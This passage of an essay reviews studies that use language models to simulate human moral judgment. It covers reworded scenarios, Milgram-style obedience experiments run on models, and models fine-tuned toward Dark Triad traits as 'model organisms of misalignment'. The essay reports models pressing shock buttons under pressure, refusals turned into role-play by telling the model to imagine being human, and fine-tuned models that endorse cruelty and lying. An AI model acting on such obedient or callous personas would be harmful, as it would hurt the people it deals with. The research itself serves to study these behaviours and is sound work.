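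Harding and colleagues' main argument is that a model's surprising verdict on a scenario no person has rated can't be interpreted without asking people. Some people might really judge that way, or the model might have reacted to an incidental feature of the wording. Harding and colleagues accept that a model's answer can shift one's expectations slightly. If GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as morally good, that is some reassurance that people would agree. But many sources of information can do the same without counting as experimental data. They add that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes on LGBT issues did in the 2000s, while a model's training text comes from a fixed period.

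When researchers edit a model, they can't check its surprising answers by asking people with the same alteration, because no such people exist.

### Changing a few words

In their 2025 paper *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues looked for failures on new cases. They changed a few words in each of 30 scenarios from the 2023 study, so that the sentence looked nearly the same but meant something different. 374 Americans rated either the originals or the reworded versions from −4 to 4. Four models rated both, ten times each. The table gives the average human and GPT-4o-mini ratings for five of the pairs.

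| Act, with the original and the changed wording | People, original | People, changed | Model, original | Model, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a costly briefcase and looking for its owner / its key | 3.36 | −0.47 | 3.64 | 3.74 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | −1.35 | 3.86 | 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 | 1.24 | −3.96 | −1.59 |
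| Leaving children in a car on a hot day for two hours / two seconds | −3.35 | −1.87 | −3.90 | −3.65 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree / a tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 | 0.80 | 3.78 | 3.61 |

On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at .97 or more, which reproduces the 2023 result. On the reworded scenarios, the correlation fell to .46 for GPT-3.5, .53 for GPT-4o-mini and .64 for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Rewording changed people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points, Llama's by 1.18, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and reworded scenarios correlated with each other at .99 and Llama's at .80, compared with .54 for people. The difference between Llama and people was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

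The fourth model, Centaur, was the most likely to succeed. BBC Science Focus' *This ‘digital brain’ could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments* describes how a team built Centaur by fine-tuning Llama on records of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. Binz and colleagues' results, published in *Nature* in 2025, are among the strongest in favour of simulation. Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose records it had not seen better than the specialised models psychologists had built for those tasks, and it still predicted well when a task's cover story changed.

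None of this helped with the reworded scenarios. Centaur's ratings correlated with people's at .61, slightly below ordinary Llama's, and shifted by 1.25 points on average. Schröder and colleagues also related original to reworded ratings and found that, for both Centaur and Llama, separate lines for people and the model fitted the data significantly better than a single shared line. The experiments in Centaur's training data dealt with memory, decision-making and problem-solving, so one plausible explanation is that millions of choices in such tasks contain little information about why looking for a briefcase's key is worse than looking for its owner.

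Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, object that many of the reworded scenarios are incoherent. People have no settled view on rescuing a tree from a kitten, or on closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito can get in, so failing to match their judgments of these scenarios is hardly a fault in a model. They report that models agree with people better on scenarios that people find clear. They also found that models' estimates of how confusing people would find a scenario tracked people's ratings, which partly answers the earlier doubt about using models to try out questions.

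The objection is reasonable for the sentences about the kitten and the mosquito, but it doesn't apply to those about the briefcase and the prisoners, which are clear. GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed from the human average by more than four points on one of these and more than five on the other. Schröder and colleagues also told both the people and the models that some of the behaviour would seem strange and that the surprising words were not errors.

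The 2026 study's own data provide stronger evidence against memorization of published ratings as the explanation. Dillion and colleagues rewrote 72 scenarios to vary how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the victim was and whether the act was intentional. They had 727 people, representative of the United States in age, gender and ethnicity, rate the old and new versions. Four models' ratings correlated with the human averages at .97 to .98 on the originals and at .89 to .95 on the new scenarios, which were unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

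Both studies tested GPT-3.5. Its ratings correlated with people's at .46 on the scenarios changed by Schröder and colleagues and at least .89 on the other study's changed scenarios, so the choice of scenarios must account for much of the dispute. Some of the gap is probably statistical. Schröder and colleagues' changes moved many of the human averages toward the middle of the scale, and errors of a given size lower a correlation more when the true values are close together. The rest may come from how they built their pairs, which keep the words but reverse the meaning.

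Their test is more relevant to the proposal. Moral psychologists make their materials similarly, changing one detail at a time, such as replacing a switch with a push or removing the five people who are saved. A model that scores well on unrelated acts but responds to familiar phrasing could fail on the comparison the experiment needs. However, none of the four models is recent, and newer ones may well distinguish between an owner and a key.

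### Levels, countries and individuals

In the 2026 results, GPT-5 had the highest overall correlation with the human averages, at .97, but the ratings from Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller open model, were closer to those averages. Qwen's mean squared error was 0.57 and GPT-5's was 1.00, which correspond to typical errors of about three-quarters of a point and one point. For comparison, when Dillion and colleagues split their human sample in half at random, the two halves' averages differed by only 0.23 points. GPT-5 was neither harsher nor more lenient than people on the whole, so a constant shift cannot explain its errors. Ratings that are too extreme at both ends would explain them, and earlier research had found that tendency in other models.

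Agreement was weaker on questions about family life. The International Social Survey Programme asked people in 32 countries about topics such as gender roles, and published the answers only after the training cutoffs of the two models tested. The models' estimates of each country's average answer correlated with the real averages at .60 for GPT-4.1 and .50 for Llama 3.3. GPT-4.1 did best in the United States, Italy, Hungary, Sweden and Germany, and worst in Denmark, Taiwan, France, Greece and Japan.

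Part of the drop probably comes from the questions rather than from the models' knowledge of other countries. It is easy to rank acts ranging from executing prisoners to sheltering runaways in roughly the right order. Opinions on family roles are closer together, so a model has to get much smaller differences right. The choice of questions will affect most comparisons between an edited model and its original in the same way.

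Predicting one person's answers is harder still. A digital twin is a model given information about a particular person and asked to answer as that person would. The 2026 study tested a simple form of this by telling Llama 3.3 the sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of residence of 16,000 real respondents. Over 547,419 answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and the respondents' actual answers was .28, which means the predictions accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in answers. Seven facts of this kind are a poor basis for predicting what a person thinks, though more detailed information might improve the predictions.

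Models' ratings also vary less than people's. In Schröder's data, people's ratings of the scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 2.93 points. Some people evidently thought the campaign admirable and others thought it outrageous. Ten runs of GPT-4o-mini gave nearly identical ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points.

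Dillion and colleagues compared five ways of using a model to estimate how people rate moral scenarios. The usual method, asking the same question hundreds of times and treating the replies as if they came from a crowd of people, was consistently among the least accurate. Asking the model directly what share of people would choose each rating, or what the average and spread of human ratings would be, generally worked better. The best wording depended on the model. GPT-5 did well when asked for the shares, but Qwen-3-32B gave usable answers to that question for only 81 of 144 scenarios.

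This result is useful for survey research, but a model asked what share of Americans would approve of an act is only an informant about Americans. The forbidden experiment needs a participant, which means asking the model whether it approves. If a researcher cleanly removed everything that made a model condemn cruelty, the model could still correctly report that most people condemn it, just as a callous person can. So the technique that best recovers human disagreement doesn't help predict how people would differ after losing their concern for others. Some might become predatory and others merely cold, but the edited model would tend to give one answer when asked for its own verdict.

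### Dilemmas, circumstances and motives

Rating single acts is a small part of moral psychology. The studies of brain-injured patients and psychopathic offenders relied on sacrificial dilemmas, and language models differ greatly in how they answer these. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim compared several models with people on the trolley problem and similar cases. Their abstract, which Roth (2026) reprints in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, reports a pronounced mismatch between GPT models and people in the first comparison. GPT-3.5 often refused to decide. GPT-4 was "outright utilitarian", and an instruction to decide by duty had little effect on its answers. Among four models from other companies, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo also leaned strongly toward utilitarian answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were closest to people's.

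An unedited model's leaning toward approving harm would distort the forbidden experiment. In the Wisconsin prison study, the low-anxious psychopaths' approval of personal harms was only 12 percentage points above that of other inmates. If an unedited model already approves 95 per cent, an edit can raise the figure by at most 5 percentage points, so even an edit that perfectly reproduced the psychopaths' deficit would show little effect. A study would have to start from a model whose approval rate is close to people's. That rules out several of the models tested, including two that researchers could edit because their weights are public.

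Models may also be biased in the other direction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, argue that models exaggerate tendencies that people also have. One of these is the preference for doing nothing, which the CNI model measures and which affects responses to dilemmas. If a model exaggerates this preference, its refusal to push the man off the bridge is even weaker evidence of concern for him than a person's refusal would be.

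In *Between Rules and Reality*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how models' moral judgments shift when the circumstances change, which is closer to the question about edits than any comparison of average ratings. They took moral dilemmas and added details that psychologists know to sway people, concerning the consequences, the emotions involved or the relationships between the characters. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break a moral rule when these details were added, but the details that swayed the models most were different from those that swayed people most. As in the invented table above, two sets of judgments can be similar across acts and still respond differently to the same change.

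Fetzer (2026), in *Who gets the kidney?*, reports a study led by researchers at Penn State University in which leading models had to allocate a single donated kidney among several patients. The models prioritised markedly different patient attributes from those people had favoured in earlier research, and they showed little of the indecision that people express in hard cases. A forced choice between two patients can completely hide this difference in indecision, because even undecided respondents have to pick someone.

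In Wu and Dreher's fraud scenario, models made human-like moral judgments but differed from people in their views of why people had acted as they did, according to the paper's title. The title of the follow-up adds that models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue. If this bias holds widely, it is a serious problem for studies of callousness, because an unedited model that underestimates how often people act from spite is a poor baseline for measuring the effects of losing concern for others. An edit that made the model attribute more malice might bring it closer to ordinary human opinion.

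This unevenness appears in more than one generation of models. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight published experiments with four leading models of the time and found that agreement with people varied from one experiment to the next. The newer studies use better models and different tasks, and agreement still depends on the task.

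### The model before the edit

Assistant training is one likely reason why models attribute so little malice. Developers fine-tune models to be helpful, honest and inoffensive before release, so the "unedited" model in an experiment has already had its moral answers adjusted. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a large study by an international group, including researchers at Helmholtz Munich, which found that this training makes models worse at imitating people, and that the loss grows with each new generation. Newer models can still rate acts more accurately, as GPT-5 did, while being worse at behaving like a particular kind of person. Rating acts requires knowledge of what most people think, which assistant training doesn't necessarily remove.

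Researchers could avoid the problem by starting from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no assistant training. Base models are less convenient because they may continue a dilemma as a story instead of answering it, which lowers the validity rate. They would still be better for at least some edits, because an edit that removes the effects of assistant training from a released model could produce similar answers to one that removes something resembling human concern. Comparing the edited model only with its unedited copy would not show which of these the edit had removed.

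The evidence so far suggests that an unedited model is a fair guide to how the average American rates an act when the description is short and clear and most people agree on whether the act is right or wrong. It is a weaker guide to average opinion on family life, especially outside the United States, and a poor guide to how opinions divide within a group. Researchers would have to check each model separately on sacrificial dilemmas. The evidence mostly suggests that models do not match how people's judgments shift when a circumstance changes, and that shift is the closest thing in these studies to the effect of an edit. The first premise therefore holds for part of moral judgment, but unfortunately patients with prefrontal damage answered like everybody else in that part.

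This limits what researchers can conclude from an edited model, even if the edit removed the right thing. GPT-4o-mini failed to distinguish between looking for the briefcase's key and looking for its owner with nothing removed. If researchers ablated a direction associated with concern for others and the edited model then rated the two actions equally, that result would not by itself show that people distinguish them out of concern for the owner. Researchers therefore need to test the unedited model on every pair of scenarios they plan to use, compare its answers with people's, and drop the pairs on which it already fails.

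## Obedience experiments run on language models

Rating a one-line description of an act is very different from sitting at a shock machine, so some researchers have run whole experiments on language models, including Milgram's, which an ethics board would no longer approve in full. These studies used unedited models, so they do not carry out the forbidden experiment, but they come closer to it than ratings do. It is hard to tell why a model's results resemble people's, and any study of an edited model will have the same problem.

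### The Turing Experiment

Aher and colleagues published the early work in 2023, using models of the GPT-3 generation. In their method, which they call a Turing Experiment, a model imitates a whole sample of participants in a known study, and researchers compare the model's results with the human ones. Turing's original test has a machine imitate only one person, well enough to fool a judge.

For the Milgram experiment, they made 100 participants by combining "Mr." and "Ms." with 50 common surnames, ten from each of five racial groups. Each participant had a separate record, which a program and the model text-davinci-002 wrote in turns:

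1. The program writes an introduction that describes Milgram's set-up and a practice round.
2. It adds the current state of the experiment, such as a wrong answer at 150 volts, and then the participant's name.
3. The model continues from the name, describing what the participant does.
4. The program takes the first sentence of that description and asks the same model two questions, each with two permitted answers: did the participant end the experiment, and did he or she give the shock? The answer with a probability above 0.5 counts.
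5. If the participant ended the experiment, the record closes. If the participant only refused, the program adds the next of Milgram's four prods and repeats the level, and a refusal after all four closes the record. Otherwise the voltage goes up.

The question about ending the experiment was added late, after pilot runs in which the model kept writing that the participant had stopped but the program continued. One participant pressed a red stop button that the model had made up. The same model writes the behaviour and classifies it, which is a weakness of the design.

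Of the 100 simulated participants, 75 went to 450 volts, compared with 65 per cent of Milgram's 40 men. With so few men in Milgram's sample, a gap of that size could easily be chance. The simulated participants who stopped early did so at a similar point to Milgram's, with 23 of the 25 stopping after the 300-volt shock, when the learner stops answering.

Because the model's training data almost certainly included accounts of Milgram's experiment, Aher and colleagues wrote a new scenario. The participant helps with a study of which voices keep a sleepy driver alert. Whenever the driver drives dangerously, the participant presses a button that briefly submerges the driver's chamber in water. After 20 submersions the driver pulls over and honks her horn, and after two more she goes silent. Again 25 of the 100 records ended early, with stopping rising sharply when the driver pulled over and when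 she went silent. There are no human results for this scenario, and it keeps the original's punishment schedule and insistent experimenter.

In another experiment in the same study, the simulated participants answered in a plainly unhuman way. When many people guess a quantity, most are wrong but the middle guess is often close, an effect known as the wisdom of crowds. Asked for the melting point of aluminium, which is 660°C, 52 people gave a median of 240°C, and the middle half of their guesses spanned 532 degrees. The median simulated participant answered exactly 660°C, as did at least half of the others. This happened with text-davinci-002, the model used for the Milgram simulation, and with the later ChatGPT and GPT-4. The original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gave widely scattered answers.

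These models could not play people who didn't know the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues call this a hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that training models to be truthful causes it. It is a bad sign for the forbidden experiment, in which the model has to behave like somebody who lacks something.

### Newer models at the shock machine

Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Social Alignment*, reran the simulation with three newer models, 50 times each. DeepSeek-V3 behaved much like Milgram's participants and rarely withdrew before 315 volts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 began withdrawing earlier. The researchers had to exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept producing apologies for being unable to pretend.

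A larger experiment in 2026 had 11 open models play the teacher instead of writing about one. The experimenter and the learner followed fixed scripts. The machine had 12 buttons, and the learner said "Ouch" at the fifth, begged to stop at the ninth and tenth, and fell silent at the eleventh. The model had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE" and could then add a comment. The experimenter could insist up to five times in a run. Each model was run 30 times in each of eight versions of the procedure, for a total of 2,640 runs.

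Ten of the 11 models pressed the last button at least once, but the published counts add up to only 800 runs that reached it, or 30 per cent. In the version closest to Milgram's, 65 of 330 runs reached it, or 20 per cent, and three models accounted for 63 of those 65. The models differed too much for an average to describe any of them. LFM2-24B, from the company Liquid AI, pressed the last button in 28 of its 30 runs in that version, while six models never did.

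The scoring also favoured obedience. The software discarded any reply it could not classify and prompted the model again, up to ten times, so a model that refused in the wrong format could be counted as obedient on the next try. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b produced about two to eight unclassifiable replies for every correctly formatted refusal, depending on the version. Many of these were probably refusals, though nobody has checked.

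Calcalist's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, an interview with the brain researcher Ziv Ben-Zion, reports a much higher figure. His team ran the experiment 80 times with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, and 79 per cent of the runs reached 450 volts. If a model refused, saying it was an AI, the researchers told it to imagine being human. Milgram's experimenter never told a reluctant teacher to imagine being someone else, and the instruction may have turned some refusals into role-play.

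Afterwards the models rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. Ben-Zion concludes that they understood what was wrong and did it anyway, which resembles what Cima and colleagues concluded about psychopaths. But unedited models are good at ranking acts by how bad they are. Rating 450 volts as less moral than 15 when asked does not show that a model made the same judgment, and acted against it, when it pressed the switch.

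### One choice or many

In Milgram's experiment, an experimenter orders participants to harm someone. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, used money instead of orders. They adapted an experiment in which people receive a sum and can spend it to weaken the electric shocks given to another person, keeping whatever is left. They gave eleven models this choice in five formats. In two, they described the situation and asked once, "What would you choose to do?" In the other three, they asked on every trial how much the model would spend. In the last of these, they also described how the other person's hand moved after each shock.

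| Format | Average money kept |
|---|---|
| Single choice, short description | £0.36 |
| Single choice, fuller description | £0.55 |
| Repeated choices | £7.28 |
| Repeated choices, more realistic setting | £7.31 |
| Repeated choices, with the hand's movements | £4.86 |

When asked once, ten of the 11 models gave up all the money to spare the other person. When the choice was repeated, most of the same models kept much of it. GPT-4o went from keeping nothing to keeping £8.14. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, kept nothing in every format. The wording also changed, from "What would you choose to do?", which invites a statement of principle, to "How much do you choose to spend this trial?", which invites a number, so the repetition may not have caused the difference.

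Zhang and colleagues report that people in the original experiment kept more money as the consequences became more real, while models kept the least when the text described the hand. They suggest that the models were responding to words associated with harm. But they state the opposite human result in their introduction, so this contrast is less certain than the effect of the format. The format effect alone shows how the forbidden experiment could mislead. If a researcher had used only the single question, most of these models would have looked perfectly selfless, and an edit that made them behave as they already did on repeated trials would have looked like a loss of concern.

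### Three explanations of a human-like result

If a model's obedience curve matches Milgram's, the model may have a tendency like the human one, in which pressure from an authority competes with reluctance to hurt someone. It may instead be reproducing a famous result from its training text. Or it may press the switch because the prompt tells it to and its developers trained it to follow instructions. These explanations predict different results when the experiment changes.

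| Change | Human-like tendency | Recall of the study | Trained instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenario with the same structure | Obedience stays similar | Obedience loses its familiar pattern | Obedience stays similar |
| Naming the famous study | Little change | Results move toward the published ones | Little change, unless the name works as an instruction |
| Making the victim a friend | Obedience falls | Obedience falls only if the model has read about such a variant | Little change |
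| Giving the same order with no authority behind it | Obedience falls | Depends on what the model has read | Little change |

The submerged driver scenario is evidence against the narrowest form of recall, since the model could not have copied that result from anywhere. The model may still be recalling the outline of such stories, in which an official insists, a victim protests, and some people stop at the protest. The result does not help to choose between the other two explanations, because both predict obedience in the new scenario. Success in this scenario also does not guarantee success in others. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* argues that there is no theoretical reason to expect a model's performance on one set of inputs to carry over to different ones.

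Models can recall psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found that 21 models could recall the items of well-known questionnaires, apply their scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a target score. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments from published papers. On the text experiments, the best model's average answers accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in people's, while one half of the human sample accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the other half. The models would have done better if they had simply recited published findings, although few of those experiments are as famous as Milgram's.

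The clearest test of recall uses another classic experiment, Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Participants said which of several lines matched a reference line after hearing a group of actors all give the same wrong answer, and they went along with the group about a third of the time. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran this experiment on three open models, either naming it in the prompt or presenting it as a routine task. Bose used both the original lines and an equivalent task with strings of invented symbols.

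When the prompt did not name the study, the models hardly ever conformed. Naming it made no difference to two Llama models, but it raised gpt-oss-120b's conformity rate from 0 to 83 per cent on the lines and from 0 to 39 per cent on the symbols. In some of its conforming replies, the model gave the correct answer and then changed it to match the group's. Llama 3.3 conformed only when the prompt both named the study and described the participant as warm and fond of group harmony. Its rate was then 46 per cent with the lines and 4 per cent with the symbols, as one would expect if it had learned about that particular experiment.

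Bose points out that the name may act as an instruction instead of a reminder, since telling a model that it is in a conformity experiment more or less tells it to conform. He proposes giving the wrong name to see whether the behaviour follows the name or the task, but has not yet done so. The same design would suit the shock experiment. Leaving out the name would not be enough, because a teacher, a learner and a row of voltage switches are easy to recognise.

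Training to follow instructions explains some results that recall of Milgram's findings does not. Aher and colleagues note that disobedience in their simulations was arguably more surprising than obedience, because the model was writing text that broke clear instructions. Zakazov and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o released three months apart and found the newer one less willing to give shocks. They attribute such differences to training after the initial text-prediction stage. Recall can hardly explain the change, since Milgram's findings were the same for both versions.

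Another of Bose's experiments shows how completely an instruction can determine a model's behaviour. In studies of reciprocity, people are more likely to grant a costly request from someone who has done them a favour. gpt-oss-120b granted every request when the prompt described it as agreeable, and almost none when the prompt described it as sceptical and independent. The favour made no difference in either case. An experimenter who looked only at the agreeable version might report that the model was very generous, although it was only following one sentence in the prompt.

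The evidence for a human-like tendency to obey is weaker. If models had such a tendency, the things that make people more or less obedient should affect models in the same way. Zakazov and colleagues tested this with personality traits, drawing on a study in which more agreeable and more conscientious people gave stronger shocks. In all three models, agreeableness had the opposite effect. Participants described as extremely agreeable stopped earlier, and with GPT-4o all of them stopped before 315 volts. Conscientiousness made no significant difference. The models seem to have treated "agreeable" as "good" and written good people as refusing to hurt others, which is a reasonable expectation but one that the human study contradicts.

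A more direct test would vary the relationship between teacher and learner. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* cites an analysis of Milgram's variations, which concluded that this relationship matters about as much as the one between teacher and experimenter. A model with a tendency like the human one should therefore refuse sooner when the learner is a friend. Researchers would need to disguise the variant, because accounts of Milgram's variations are also in print.

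Instruction-following, combined with general knowledge of how such stories go, probably explains most of these results, and recall of particular studies explains some of them in some models. An edit could act on any of the three, which matters for the forbidden experiment. Suppose researchers ablate a direction associated with concern for others and obedience rises from 75 to 90 per cent. The edit may have removed reluctance to hurt the learner, or it may have made the model more compliant in general. As a control, the same experimenter could give tedious but harmless orders, such as reading the word list again 20 times. If the edited model also obeys these orders more often than the unedited model, the rise in obedience is only weak evidence about concern.

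### Distress on the page

Psychologists believe Milgram's participants were in a real conflict partly because they trembled and sweated. Nobody had asked them to tremble, and most people cannot sweat on purpose. In the 2026 experiment with 11 models, the models' comments also expressed distress while they kept pressing buttons, though the researchers have not counted how often. These comments come from the same process as the rest of the reply, so unlike sweat, they are not a separate source of evidence.

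One record that Aher and colleagues print shows how little such text may mean. A simulated Mr. Lopez keeps giving shocks after the learner has gone silent. At 360 volts he sweats and shakes, at 375 he visibly panics, and at 405 he gives one last shock and runs out of the room. At 420 he is still outside, listening to the learner's screams, although the program has just stated that the learner makes no noise. The experimenter then prods the absent Mr. Lopez four times, and he refuses each time. The passage reads like a story whose writer built up the drama and lost track of events. The sweating and shaking match Milgram's published description, and the screams are what a reader would expect in a story about torture.

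Distress in the text can still affect what a model does next. In some versions of the 2026 experiment, the software deleted the model's earlier comments and left only its record of presses and refusals. When there were no threats and no presses inserted by the software, deleting the comments raised the number of runs reaching the last button from 65 to 105 out of 330. DeepSeek-V3 reached it in 18 of 30 runs, up from none.

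One interpretation is that the comments recorded a growing reluctance, which the model lost when the software deleted them. The researchers favour a simpler explanation, that a column of "PRESSED" makes another "PRESSED" more likely, and comments interrupt the column. Researchers could test these explanations by replacing the model's comments with remarks of similar length, some distressed and some about the weather. If remarks about the weather reduced obedience just as much, the distress would not explain the effect. If only the distressed remarks reduced it, their content would matter, but that could still be because a story in which the teacher has voiced horror is more likely to continue with a refusal.

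These experiments don't settle whether a model could suffer. They are also hard to apply to moral psychology, because Milgram's men believed a stranger was in pain in the next room, and he was studying the conflict this caused. When a model plays the teacher, there is no stranger, and when it writes about a teacher named Mr. Lopez, the teacher is fictional too. The text can still show how the model predicts a person under that pressure would behave, though the result for agreeableness suggests that this prediction can be wrong even about the direction of an effect.

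## Models retrained toward antisocial traits

The models in the obedience experiments kept the values their developers had given them. To study the loss of concern for others, researchers have to change those values, and *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, by Roshni Lulla and colleagues, is probably the closest existing example. The team measured antisocial traits in people, fine-tuned models toward the same traits, and gave the models some of the tests the people had taken. They conclude that the changes in the models closely mirrored human antisocial profiles. The proposal depends on that conclusion being true.

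The Dark Triad is a cluster of three traits that ordinary people have to differing degrees: Machiavellianism, narcissism (a grandiose and easily wounded view of oneself) and psychopathy (here, callousness short of a clinical diagnosis).

### The traits in people

Lulla and colleagues recruited 318 people online and measured the three traits with a 27-item questionnaire. The participants judged ten congruent dilemmas, where the harm serves no greater good, and ten incongruent ones, where it does. In a deception task, they sent six messages to a stranger. In three, they could gain money by lying at the stranger's expense. In the other three, telling the truth benefited the stranger at little or no cost to the participant. They also played gambling and risk-taking games, though technical problems left complete data for only 277 people.

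A 36-item empathy questionnaire measured cognitive empathy, affective resonance (sympathy and compassion) and affective dissonance (reactions such as joy at another person's pain). The name "affective dissonance" is misleading because a high score is the healthy one. Scores range from near 1 for someone who often enjoys others' suffering to near 5 for someone who never does.

The researchers then predicted each trait from all the other measures, using a method that drops those that add little. Approving harm in incongruent dilemmas was the strongest positive predictor of Machiavellianism, while approving it in congruent dilemmas added almost nothing. Low scores on the two affective scales were the main predictors of psychopathy, and the method dropped both kinds of dilemma. Narcissism was associated with higher cognitive empathy and more lying.

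When tested on people left out of the calculation, these predictions accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in psychopathy and 26 per cent in Machiavellianism. For narcissism the figure was below zero, which means that guessing the average for everybody would have worked better. These data therefore provide no reliable human profile of narcissism for a model to mirror.

Lulla and colleagues describe affective dissonance as the central deficit connecting the three traits, but their network analysis ranked affective resonance first, at 1.21, and affective dissonance third, at 1.00. The analysis ranks measures by the total strength of their links to the others. The difference matters for the forbidden experiment because a person who loses resonance stops caring about others' pain, while a person with a low dissonance score enjoys it.

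### Fine-tuning on questionnaire answers

The researchers turned older questionnaires into training data for the models. Each prompt asked how the model would respond to one statement, and the target reply was strong agreement or strong disagreement, whichever scored higher on the trait. The training data covered 36 statements for Machiavellianism, 40 for narcissism and 64 for psychopathy, although the researchers had to drop 20 of the psychopathy statements for OpenAI's models because of the company's usage policies. They balanced the items so that half the target replies were agreements, to guard against simply teaching a model to agree.

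The researchers fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all now old. They made four "dark" versions of each model, one for each of the three traits and one for all three combined, and four "light" versions trained on the opposite answers. Each of the 56 fine-tuned models took the tests five times. The table gives average results for the unedited models and the dark versions.

| Training | Harm approved, congruent | Harm approved, incongruent | Selfish lies, out of 3 |
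|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 49.6% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellianism | 54.0% | 71.2% | 1.43 |
| Narcissism | 40.3% | 67.5% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathy | 50.2% | 70.6% | 1.53 |
| All three traits | 44.3% | 71.9% | 1.44 |

These changes are large for so little training. Affective dissonance scores also fell, from 4.64 in the unedited models to 2.39 in the Machiavellian ones. The light versions' scores on the trait questionnaire moved in the opposite direction.

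Process dissociation is a calculation that separates deciding by consequences (U) from deciding by the duty not to harm (D). Calculated from the unedited models' averages, U is 0.27 and D is 0.69. After training on all three traits, U is 0.28 and D is 0.39. If models can lose their aversion to harm without losing attention to consequences, the result should look about like this.

A general readiness to act would produce almost the same results in the Machiavellian models as a loss of concern. Suppose that training made them choose the proposed action 42 per cent of the time whatever the dilemma, and answer as before the rest of the time. They would then reject the harm in 45 per cent of congruent dilemmas and 29 per cent of incongruent ones. The actual figures were 46 and 29 per cent. The calculations for both explanations use averages over seven quite different models, so they are rough,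 but the data could be reanalysed model by model. Dilemmas designed for the CNI model, which measures the preference for inaction separately, would also help.

### Where the mirror fails

If training on a trait reproduced that trait, the narcissistic models should stand out for narcissism and the psychopathic ones for psychopathy. The next table gives scores on the trait questionnaire that the human participants took, which shares no items with the training data. Brackets show the change from the unedited models.

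| Training | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
| Narcissism | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |
| All three traits | 3.99 (+1.26) | 3.76 (+1.11) | 3.57 (+1.41) |

Most of the table looks like one general shift toward nastiness. Every version scored highest on Machiavellianism and rose most on psychopathy, and training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy scores more than training on psychopathy did. Narcissism training had a slightly specific effect, since it raised narcissism more than training on either of the other single traits did. Lulla and colleagues correctly point out that Machiavellianism and psychopathy are also more closely correlated in people than either is with narcissism.

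The word "mirror" overstates how well the models' answers to the dilemmas match the human results. In people, only the incongruent dilemmas substantially predicted Machiavellianism, but the Machiavellian models' approval of harm rose more on congruent dilemmas (32 percentage points) than on incongruent ones (22). The psychopathic models' approval of congruent harm more than doubled, although neither kind of dilemma helped predict psychopathy in people. Some association could still exist, because the statistical method may have dropped the dilemmas for overlapping with the empathy scores. The models also differ from the six patients with prefrontal damage, who all rejected harms that served no greater good.

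The empathy scores also suggest something other than simple indifference. The Machiavellian models' mean dissonance score was 2.39, below the middle of the scale, so on average their answers endorsed enjoying other people's suffering more than they rejected it. Results varied much more than before training, with the standard deviation rising from 0.36 to 1.33. A researcher who wanted a model of lost concern would have produced, in at least some of these cases, a model whose answers describe it as cruel.

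A more basic difficulty in comparing the two studies is that the human results are associations between people, while the model results are effects of training. Suppose that harsh childhoods make people both distrustful and ready to approve of harm. Machiavellianism scores would then correlate with approval of harm even if making an adult more distrustful had no effect on their moral judgments. A study by the economist David Dickinson, described in App State's *Research from economics faculty on personality types and moral choice*, has the same limit. It found that people with darker personalities were less generous and more likely to be dishonest, but it compared different people, so it cannot show how one person's behavior would change if their personality darkened.

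People's answers about themselves are also a poor guide to their conduct. Hedrih (2026), in *The link between dark personality traits and online toxicity is more nuanced*, reports that people with darker traits said they behaved worse online, but those traits had no measurable link with what they wrote in 57,000 Reddit comments. In the fine-tuned models, questionnaire answers, responses to dilemmas and lying all shifted together. People are less consistent than this, so the models' consistency is weaker evidence of a real personality than it may appear.

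Lulla and colleagues left the gambling and risk games out of the model tests because those games depend on learning from trial to trial. The omission is reasonable, since the games had predicted the traits only weakly in people, but it limits the comparison to tasks that a model can complete by writing a number. The models also overfitted to the short replies in their training data, which made them worse at following instructions and less useful in general, and this damage has no counterpart in the human sample.

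### What the models had already read

The training data was closer to the tests than the researchers' account implies. They stress that the data contained no explicit instructions to deceive, endorse harm or reject empathy, and that the models still changed on all three. But the target answers had the models agree that they would cheat if they were unlikely to be caught, and deny that they usually felt guilty after hurting someone. From these answers alone, a reader could guess how a person who gave them would respond to the dilemmas.

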